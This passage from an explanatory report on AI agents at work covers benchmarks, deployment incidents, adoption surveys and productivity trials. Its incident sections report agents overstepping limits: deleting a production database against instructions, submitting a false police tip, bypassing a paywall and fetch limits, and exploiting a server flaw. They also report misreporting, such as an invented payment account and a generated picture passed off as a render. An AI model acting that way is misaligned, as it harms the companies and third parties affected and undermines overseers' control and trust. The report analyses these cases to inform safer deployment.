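| ORGWorld | Simulated workdays completed | 69.6%, Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Procedures that leave the databases correct | 51%, Fable 5, July 2026 |
| Berkeley benchmark | Professional tasks completed | about 25%, July 2026 |
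| GDPx | Marks on specialist tasks, some all-or-nothing | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 15.8%, Fable 5, July 2026 |

The results at the top of this table could be cited to support enthusiasm about AI, and those at the bottom to support scepticism. None of the percentages is the share of office work that AI can do. Estimating that share would require a representative sample of work and a standard for accepting it that employers agreed on, and every test here falls short on at least one of the two.

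The scoring also affects how far apart the models look. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were only four points apart (51% and 47%), but on the freelance projects in the same month Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5. Scoring a whole workday can magnify small differences, because errors compound over the day's duties as they do over the steps of a long task. An agent with a 96% chance of completing each duty and one with an 85% chance would both look competent to somebody who watched a single duty. If a day has ten duties, the first agent would complete all of them on about two days in three, and the second on only one day in five.

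The best model differs between tests. Fable 5.2 was far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks but a little behind it on GDPx. A company choosing between them would learn more from trying both on twenty of its own past projects than from either ranking.

### How the agents fail

Agents often lack information that an employee would have. Ho thought that Claude's article suffered more from weak data analysis and a lack of information about his preferences than from bad prose. An employee learns such preferences over months, from corrections and overheard complaints. Writing them down only partly solves the problem. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart too crowded to read comfortably, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one for the same task. The examples all left out a lot of detail, but the model didn't infer that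 it should do the same.

At other times the agent has all the facts but misses the important one. The data company Surge AI tests agents on tax work with 50 simulated clients and 1,789 files. In an example from its *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past around the end of August 2027.

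Anna hadn't asked about that deadline, so a strict grader could give the agent full marks, but a good accountant would have told her anyway. GPT-6 Astra failed in a similar way with the token limit. It ran the experiment it had planned but missed the one fact that made the result worthless. Hong found the same weakness in the November round, where models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

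The November models also tended to stop at their first attempt, presumably because they couldn't see what was wrong with it, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety added its critic after finding that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and it reports that the critic improved the results. But an AI critic has limits. An automated judge that the Center built greatly overrated the freelance work of newer models.

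Unfinished and corrupt files should be the easiest failures to fix. A program can check that a file opens, that a video has sound and lasts 60 seconds, and that every file the client requested is there. An agent needs no taste or knowledge of the client to run these checks and repair what fails. Such repairs could raise scores quickly, but only on projects where the rest of the work was already good enough.

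Checks like these can't catch a file that is complete but wrong. For the bathroom renovation, the client wanted photorealistic pictures of the new design. A professional would make these by building a 3D model of the room and rendering it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the agent used an image generator to make a picture of a bathroom and delivered that as the render. The picture opened properly and looked professional. A client would have found the problem only by opening the 3D model, or when the builder asked for the same room from another angle.

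## What goes wrong when agents are put to work

A mistake in a test only lowers a score, but an agent at work can spend money, send messages and change or delete a company's records, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone has looked at them.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to clean up the old client folders, which could mean archiving them or deleting them. The agent assumes it means deleting them. It works from an administrator's account, so it can delete anything, and the storage system erases the folders permanently without asking for confirmation. The agent then reports that it has tidied 340 folders, and the manager is pleased, thinking they were archived. The manager discovers the loss months later, when an auditor asks for a contract that was in one of them. A clearer instruction, a question from the agent, a more limited account or a recycle bin would have prevented the loss.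 If the agent had reported that it deleted the folders, the manager would have discovered the loss the same day.

The table marks where this chain broke in three real cases.

| Link in the chain | Office shop, 2025 | Deleted database, April 2026 | False police tip, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Held: make a profit | Held: no destructive commands | Broke: nothing about submitting forms |
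| Assumption | Broke: invented a payment account | Broke: guessed what a deletion would affect | Broke: treated a live form as practice material |
| Permissions | Broke: agent controlled prices | Broke: agent found a key that could delete everything | Broke: agent could submit forms on live websites |
| Check before acting | Broke: no manager to approve decisions | Broke: no confirmation, backups in the same place | Broke: no approval step |
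| Report afterwards | Broke: agent insisted it was a person | Doubtful: an explanation written on request | Broke: nobody noticed for 72 days |

### An agent runs a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison's post, also called *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which said that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

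The shop lost money. When Anthropic announced the project's second phase, it recalled that employees had goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that the agent repeatedly mispriced goods and made up an account on the payment app Venmo. On 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent security staff many panicked messages.

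Some of these errors came from the model alone. It invented a payment account and claimed to own a blazer, and no tool or permission led it to do either. The agent lost money on tungsten cubes partly because it gave in to haggling, but also because anyone who wanted a discount could message it directly and nobody had to approve its prices. If a person had reviewed every sale below cost, the same model would have lost much less.

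Anthropic decided not to hire the agent and then changed most of the set-up for a second phase in late 2025. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it a customer database and a better web browser. It also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set goals and approve strategies. The weeks of losses largely stopped and the shop became profitable, but The Decoder judges that the second phase also exposed deep flaws in how agents work on their own.

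The model, the tools and the supervision all changed at about the same time, so the profit doesn't measure how much the model itself had improved at running a shop. An AI manager is also a weaker check than a human one, because it probably misses many of the same things as the AI shopkeeper. The experiment cost little mainly because the shop was tiny, and the agent could lose little more than its balance and stock.

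### An agent deletes a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the production database, the live one that customers depend on, and its backups in nine seconds. It did this with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

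*Cursor + Claude Just Nuked a Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) explains how this happened. The agent was working on a routine task when it found a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for programs, which the agent found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to add web addresses, but it also worked for deletions. Railway kept the backups inside the volume, so deleting it erased them too. *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* (globalcommunityweekly) quotes Crane as saying that there was "zero confirmation" before the deletion, and reports that the latest backup he could recover was three months old.

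The model made a bad guess and also disobeyed an instruction. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the model had been told not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. A written rule makes a forbidden action less likely but does not prevent it. A token that could only add web addresses would have made the deletion impossible, however badly the model guessed.

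Accounts differ on who gave the agent that power. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS let the agent work on live systems with production-level access. That puts more of the blame on the company than the account of a stray token does. Both accounts can be true, since the token was in a file the agent could read.

Crane blamed "systemic failures" and criticised Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and the way the industry markets AI safety. His case against the interface is strong, because people also delete databases by mistake, and it let a company's data be erased without confirmation. But PocketOS could have recovered much faster if it had kept a recent copy elsewhere. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly and helped to restore data within an hour of joining the discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding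 Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). By then the outage had lasted more than a day, and PocketOS still faced weeks of reconstruction.

### Why an agent's confession proves little

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer. The agent wrote that it had skipped basic checks, assumed the wrong environment and guessed. Many news outlets called this a confession in their headlines.

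Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model writes explanations, like everything else, by producing text that fits what came before, and an apology fits very well after a disaster and an angry question. The model would probably have apologised just as readily for something it hadn't done. The command log is much better evidence because it can show whether the agent ran any check before the deletion, though not why it skipped one.

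Breunig was writing about a different dispute, in which some users accused Claude in November 2026 of silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. They had some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had earlier built hidden limits on such work into Claude Fable 5 and had backed down after researchers objected. As his title suggests, Breunig thinks an over-eager agent can look like a saboteur. When a project goes wrong, there are therefore at least three possible explanations: a mistake, an unwanted initiative or a deliberate limit. The model's own account won't settle which is right.

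### An agent sends the police a false tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real websites and servers. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

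In the best-documented case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces much of what followed. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and added that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty, asked the police to get in touch, and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

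Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A list of prohibitions covers only what its writer thought of. Claude may even have been following the list when it left out a name. According to Anthropic, Claude seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. If so, its error was to treat a real murder inquiry as practice material, which no sensible person would have done.

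The model could make that error only because Anthropic had given it access to live websites and let it submit forms without approval. Human supervision also failed, as Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date the police were warned, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October.

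The police called the delay "unacceptable". They then searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic describes the impact of all the cases as minimal. That fairly describes the outcome, but in this case a spam filter on somebody else's website stopped the tip, and a more convincing one might have got through.

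### Agents that work around obstacles

Most of the other cases in the report have a different cause, which Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) reports that an old version of a state agency's website issued access tokens to visitors. The model requested one and used it to get public totals that the state charges for. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and Anthropic says it has since blocked such actions.

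A missing practice environment can have the same effect. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice pages failed to load. Fortune describes what is apparently the same incident, in which the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

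Similarly, when the PocketOS agent hit a credential problem, it found another key instead of stopping to ask. Developers usually want persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first error is no use on a long task. A better model should make fewer bad guesses, but it will also be better at getting past restrictions. Haiku 4.5's false tip took no skill, whereas another model in the report, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there.

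Newer models seem more restrained in some respects. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of destructive actions during programming. Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, took destructive actions in 40% to 48% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 18% to 25%. The testers had written the start of the models' responses, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour rarer, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It is also moving its internal agents to systems with stronger containment, and has built a tool that blocked every case in the report in testing. Blocking known cases is the minimum, and a harder test is how well the tool handles new workarounds.

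### How working deployments limit failure

Many companies with agents in daily use had already decided not to rely on the model alone. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Among these systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate the results. Over half serve the company's own employees. Teams said they launch internally first because internal mistakes do less harm and someone is around to catch them. Even agents for outside customers usually assist an expert, who makes the final check.

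Stopping an agent after ten steps limits how far errors can compound. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, compared with 37% for 100 steps. If a person then corrects any errors, the next ten steps start without them.

A simple formula shows what each precaution contributes:

expected loss = p × (1 − c) × L

Here p is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action, c is the chance that a check stops it, and L is the loss that remains after any recovery. Narrow tasks and better models lower p, human approval raises c, and backups and undo buttons lower L. Almost any company can copy its database daily. For PocketOS, a backup from the previous day would have cut the lost data from about 90 days' worth to one. To reduce the expected loss as much without a backup, the model would have had to make such errors about 90 times less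 often, and few companies can improve a model that much.

Human approval works less well than the formula suggests if people have to give it too often. Someone who has approved 99 harmless requests may not read the hundredth, so it makes sense to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. In the cases above, a person would have had to confirm any sale below cost, any deletion of live data and any form sent to an outside website. The wait would often be acceptable, since 66% of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied can take minutes or longer to respond.

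*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' figures and attributes this caution to the models, which it says are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. That is probably only part of the reason. Banks require a second signature when even a competent new clerk sends a large payment, so some of these limits would make sense with much better models. Upgrades are also risky. Some of the teams kept old models running because a newer one had broken an agent whose instructions and tests were built around the old model's behavior.

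The survey took place between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The ten-step limit is probably out of date for programming, where the best models can now finish some tasks that take a person a week. Respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and from events for agent builders, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is better evidence of how careful teams get agents to work than of what the average company does, which the surveys in the next section cover.

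### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Incident reports can't show how often AI agents fail, because they include the failures but not the total number of runs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Agents would be too dangerous to use if those cases came from 1,000 runs, but if they came from a billion, agents caused damage only about once in five million runs. Uneventful runs, such as an agent filing an invoice correctly, don't make the news, so nobody outside the companies can count them.

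The count of failures is unreliable too. Companies have little reason to announce their own accidents, and they don't know about all of them, as the police tip shows. Reporters prefer dramatic ones. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season of a television show. Official-looking collections, such as the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), have the same gap. The monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that covers the agent, the outage and the harm. A list of such entries can grow because agents have become worse, more people use them, or more people report what goes wrong.

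Anthropic's October report has this problem. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Anthropic could have avoided this, since two of its other reports do include counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers Claude models that gained access to outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

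| What was counted | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test, with internet access and without the usual safeguards | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of security tests that might have had internet access | 3 | about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many tests unrelated to security | 4 | about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

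The rates differ by a factor of about 25 million, mostly because the runs were so different. A model that can't reach the internet can't break into an outside system, so including millions of such runs lowers the rate without reducing the risk. AISI's test was biased toward a higher rate, because it asked the model to hack and removed protections that ordinary customers get. With only 43 runs, the true rate for that test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The first search also missed an incident because Anthropic had not realised that some of the tests had internet access.

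Developers can calculate better figures from their own records. According to hugobowne's summary, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found that it got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long job can take hundreds. At exactly 0.01%, a job of 200 responses would have a 2% chance of including at least one such case, so even this low rate could matter to a company that runs thousands of jobs a week.

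A company that uses agents can also estimate error rates from its own runs, provided that it logs the uneventful ones and checks a sample of them for errors nobody noticed. It needs many runs, because even after 300 independent runs without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). That is far too high for an error such as deleting the customer database.

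## What adoption surveys and productivity studies can show

Company surveys, unlike incident reports, provide a total from which to calculate a rate. But people who quote the best-known figures often get that total wrong, and none of these figures measures how often AI fails at a task.

People most often cite three figures as proof that AI fails in companies. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from AI. Cisco's *Agentic AI is here. It's time for security to catch up* (2026) reported that 85% of organisations were trying out or using agents, but only 5% had them in production. Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

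| | MIT NANDA | Cisco | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 52 interviews and 153 survey responses | IT and security leaders among Cisco's customers, number not given | Nobody; analysts made a forecast |
| What the figure counts | Organisations with a custom AI tool in production | Organisations at each stage of using agents | Agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 |
| What counts as success | A "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, according to users or executives | Agents in "broad production" | Not defined |
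| Who benefits | Researchers who develop agent systems | Cisco, which sells security for agents | Gartner, which sells advice on such projects |

### The 95% failure rate

MIT NANDA's figure covers only custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. Most of the other 95% therefore never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares counting them as failures to counting Tinder users who have never been on a date as failed marriages. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot put a tool into production.

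That quarter is also uncertain. Wiblin points out that 5% of 52 interviews is two or three organisations. If three out of ten pilots succeeded, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. MIT NANDA calls the figures only "directionally accurate" and warns that organisations may have defined success differently.

The test was also strict. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a definition that required a measured return six months after the pilot, so a tool that had only broken even by then would have failed. Pilots old enough to pass that test by the summer of 2025 must have run largely on models from 2024.

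General chatbots did much better than custom tools. Only 40% of the companies had bought a chatbot subscription, but people at more than 90% regularly used their own accounts for work. One corporate lawyer still drafted in ChatGPT after her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, although the tool's vendor said that both ran on the same underlying model. If the vendor was right, the tool's shortcomings came from something other than the model.

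MIT NANDA asked people what most often held projects back. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, and concerns about model quality came second. Yet the same publication lists model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back. It attributes the problem to tools that don't learn or remember, and recommends agents with persistent memory. NANDA is a project to design protocols for an internet full of autonomous agents (Fortune 2025), and Wiblin found that all four authors work on agent systems. They may be right about memory, but their respondents' answers are better evidence than their interpretation of those answers.

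### Cisco's 5% and Gartner's 40%

Cisco's 85% combines early experiments, pilots, limited tests in production and the 5%. Many people take it to mean only companies running pilots, but at least 22% of the organisations were running those limited tests. On its blog, Cisco describes the 5% as having agents in "broad production", but the press release launching its security products for agents omits the word "broad" (Cisco, 2026). Nearly 60% of respondents considered security the main barrier. Cisco had surveyed people responsible for IT and security, and finance directors might have been more worried about cost.

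Cisco's *The Race to Agentic AI*, an earlier survey of 650 executives in September 2025, found that 19% of their organisations had agents in production. The gap between that figure and the later survey's 5% probably comes mostly from the word "broad" and from who answered, since it is unlikely that three quarters of those organisations withdrew their agents over the winter. The earlier survey also left out organisations that had no plans for agents in the next year, but taking the 15% with no plans out of the later survey would only raise its 5% to 6%. Of the 123 organisations with agents in production in 2025, 43% said they were already getting a meaningful return.

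Gartner has not published a method for its forecast. Its press release also reports a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organisations had invested in agents (19% said a significant amount, 42% a conservative one) and didn't ask about cancellations, so it doesn't appear to be the basis for the forecast. Gartner expects projects to end because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It doesn't compare its 40% with the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, so a reader can't tell whether 40% is high.

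Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones, while others had relabelled chatbots and older automation as agents. Some of the cancelled "agent" projects will therefore not have used real agents.

The same press release predicted that a third of business applications would include agents by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted 40% by the end of 2026. People who sell agents have an obvious reason to quote this newer forecast, while those who think AI is failing quote the predicted cancellations. Both predictions could come true if companies drop their own projects and get agents inside software they already pay for.

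### Timing programmers with and without AI

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by assigning AI use at random and measuring how long the work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR did this with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

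Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Because the programmers chose the tasks before the coin toss, extra lines of code or jobs split into several could not make AI look more productive. But the setting was difficult for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and the programmers already knew them very well. Earlier experiments on simpler tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings or later models, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The finding that people judge their own speed poorly may hold for longer, since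 it depends less directly on the model.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new programmers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect.

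METR considers even these results unreliable, because too many programmers were by then refusing to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

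A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out tasks where it helps. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the programmer keeps two of those three out of the trial, the measured saving is about 6%.

The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to speed up substantially. This fits METR's suspicion that the trial understates the benefit. It also suggests that the programmers' expectations were still too high, at least for the tasks they were willing to submit.

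### What workers report

Workers report larger gains in surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much faster AI made them, and the median answer was three times. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them even though they matter little. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might barely improve the project.

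METR has doubts about the survey answers. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably not typical.

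Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best sample of ordinary workers. In July 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. They came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses at random, so nobody could sign up just because they had strong views about AI.

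Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task and in 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, regardless of how much of the task AI did. That leaves nearly half of the partly assisted tasks with no reported change in time.

The one-in-six figure is not a failure rate because, as Epoch AI points out, a task may take longer when AI gets in the way, but also when the worker does more of it or does it better. An analyst who used to make one chart and now makes five may spend longer and be pleased with the result. But workers may also have failed to notice some of the tasks that AI slowed down, just as METR's programmers thought they were saving time when they were losing it.

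Workers used 66% of the AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. This can be consistent with Epoch's own office tests, in which no model met the standard for an employee, because the workers chose which tasks to give to AI and usually gave it only part of the job. They may also have accepted output with mistakes they hadn't spotted, as the lawyers who filed invented cases did.

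The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) suggests that AI typically saves its users a modest amount of time. In the survey, 55% of workers had used AI in their jobs by March 2026. Among those who had used it in the past week, 25% thought they had saved less than an hour and 31% thought they had saved one to two hours, which is at most 5% of a 40-hour week.

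### Four set-ups and 44 invoices

Companies can also get poor results by choosing the wrong model, which may be the strongest one. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, Teo describes a master's project at MIT with a company that handles over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. Teo and a co-author built agents that investigate invoice errors and pass unresolved cases to a person. They then ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

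The premium combination resolved 40 without help, a budget one resolved 42, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Every failure involved duplicate invoices, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules. The strongest model hedged on borderline matches that weaker models flagged. In the fourth combination, Teo kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. The agent then used about 68% more computation per invoice because it first had to clean up badly extracted text.

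Teo acknowledges that 44 invoices is a small sample. The best combination did better than the worst on four invoices and worse on none. If two equally good systems differed on four invoices, one of them would win all four one time in eight. The test invoices also had clearly defined errors, so the results can't show which model would best handle an ambiguous invoice.

A larger test had a similar result. SaaStr, an investor's blog, reports that the software company Rippling scored 2,100 agent runs per model on real payroll data, and that the cheapest model tied with the most expensive. The leading models scored within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Rippling had spent five months adapting its instructions and tools to one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that this raised that model's score by a point or two, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models in the group.

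Once several models can do a narrow task almost perfectly, extra capability adds little, and cost and fit decide which model is best. These results don't show that capability is useless for other work. A company that found a budget model good enough for processing invoices would be wrong to expect it to do equally well at designing experiments.

The invoice company also had a much larger gap between regional divisions, unrelated to the choice of model. One division already processed 97% of its invoices without a person, and another only 67%. Teo attributes the remaining manual work to problems such as suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment, and credit notes that the existing systems couldn't handle.

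### Why low adoption has no single explanation

A company may avoid agents because they make too many mistakes, but it may also have other reasons. They lead to different predictions about what will happen when a better model comes out:

| What holds the company back | What to expect from a better model |
|---|---|
| Unreliable models | Use rises within months, starting with tasks the old model narrowly failed |
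| Poor data | Little change until someone cleans up the records, unless the model can work with messy ones |
| Liability | Little change until contracts, insurers or courts settle who pays for mistakes |
| Cost | Use rises only if the work is worth the price of the model plus the checking |
| Slow reorganisation | Use rises gradually over years, with no jump when the model comes out |
| Old models still in use | No change until the company switches, then a jump |

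Several of these obstacles usually apply at once. Suppose that models are reliable enough for the intended job in 20% of companies, that half of all companies have usable data, and that half have settled who is liable. If the three conditions are independent, only 5% of companies meet all of them. Perfectly reliable models would raise that to 25%. Adoption would then be five times higher, but a critic could still point out that three quarters of companies were not using agents.

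A single survey can't separate these causes, because all of them produce the same low number. Changes over time are more useful. Within months in 2025, programmers increasingly refused to work without AI as agents improved, which suggests that tool quality had been a large part of what held them back. The gap between the two invoice divisions points instead to data and procedures, since both belonged to the same company. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had kept old models because a newer one broke their agents, so those teams' results would be weak evidence about the newest models.

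Anyone citing low adoption as evidence against a capability claim therefore needs to show that the companies tried the model in question on suitable data and rejected it because of its mistakes. None of the three famous figures shows this.

### Invention, application and diffusion

The best-known explanation that doesn't depend on the models' failures comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study. The essay separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the development of applications and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those applications and change how they work. Each stage moves at its own pace. A new model can double a benchmark score on release, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who signs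 off on the output.

Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place, and they gained little. The large gains came decades later, once factories had a small motor on each machine and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work. On this view, today's companies are still at the stage of the single large motor, and low returns are what anyone should expect even from an excellent technology. (Narayanan and Kapoor also base a view of AI risk on this account, which the section on risk forecasts covers.)

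The strongest objection to the comparison with electricity is that an agent may be able to do some of the reorganising itself, whereas electricity could not redesign the factory. A company doesn't reorganise its offices for each new employee, because the employee reads the manuals, asks questions and adapts to the odd filing system. A sufficiently good agent could do the same and clean up the supplier records. It also needs no new machinery, because people can use it on the computers they already have. Less than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, more than half of American workers had used AI in their jobs, and many of MIT NANDA's respondents had started without their employers' permission.

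Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that using a tool is much easier than reorganising work around it. The July survey supports them. AI did all or nearly all of the work for only 10% of people who design software or computer systems, and for fewer than 7% of people doing each of the other nine tasks. Saving two hours a week is also a much smaller change than redesigning a factory.

Which side is right depends partly on reliability. An agent that needs constant checking can't take over the reorganisation, and the company has to build its procedures around the agent's mistakes. If agents become dependable enough to treat as colleagues, much of that work disappears, and the history of electricity becomes a poorer guide to how AI will spread. Adoption could then speed up quite suddenly after years in which surveys showed little change.

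Adoption could also speed up in some places long before others. AI companies employ many programmers, control their own data and can use new models before anyone else, so few of the barriers that slow down a bank or a hospital apply to them. Low adoption among Cisco's customers is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI companies can start using AI in their own research.

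## Why demonstrations and scores differ from everyday performance

Even a company with clean data and the newest model will often get worse results than the published ones, because testers tend to give a model advantages that ordinary users don't. They may count the best of many attempts, choose tasks that are easy to mark, supply everything the model needs, or use a grader that misses defects. Sometimes the test questions have leaked into the training data. Tests can also understate ability when the tools are poor, the budget is too small or the questions are faulty.

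### The best of many attempts

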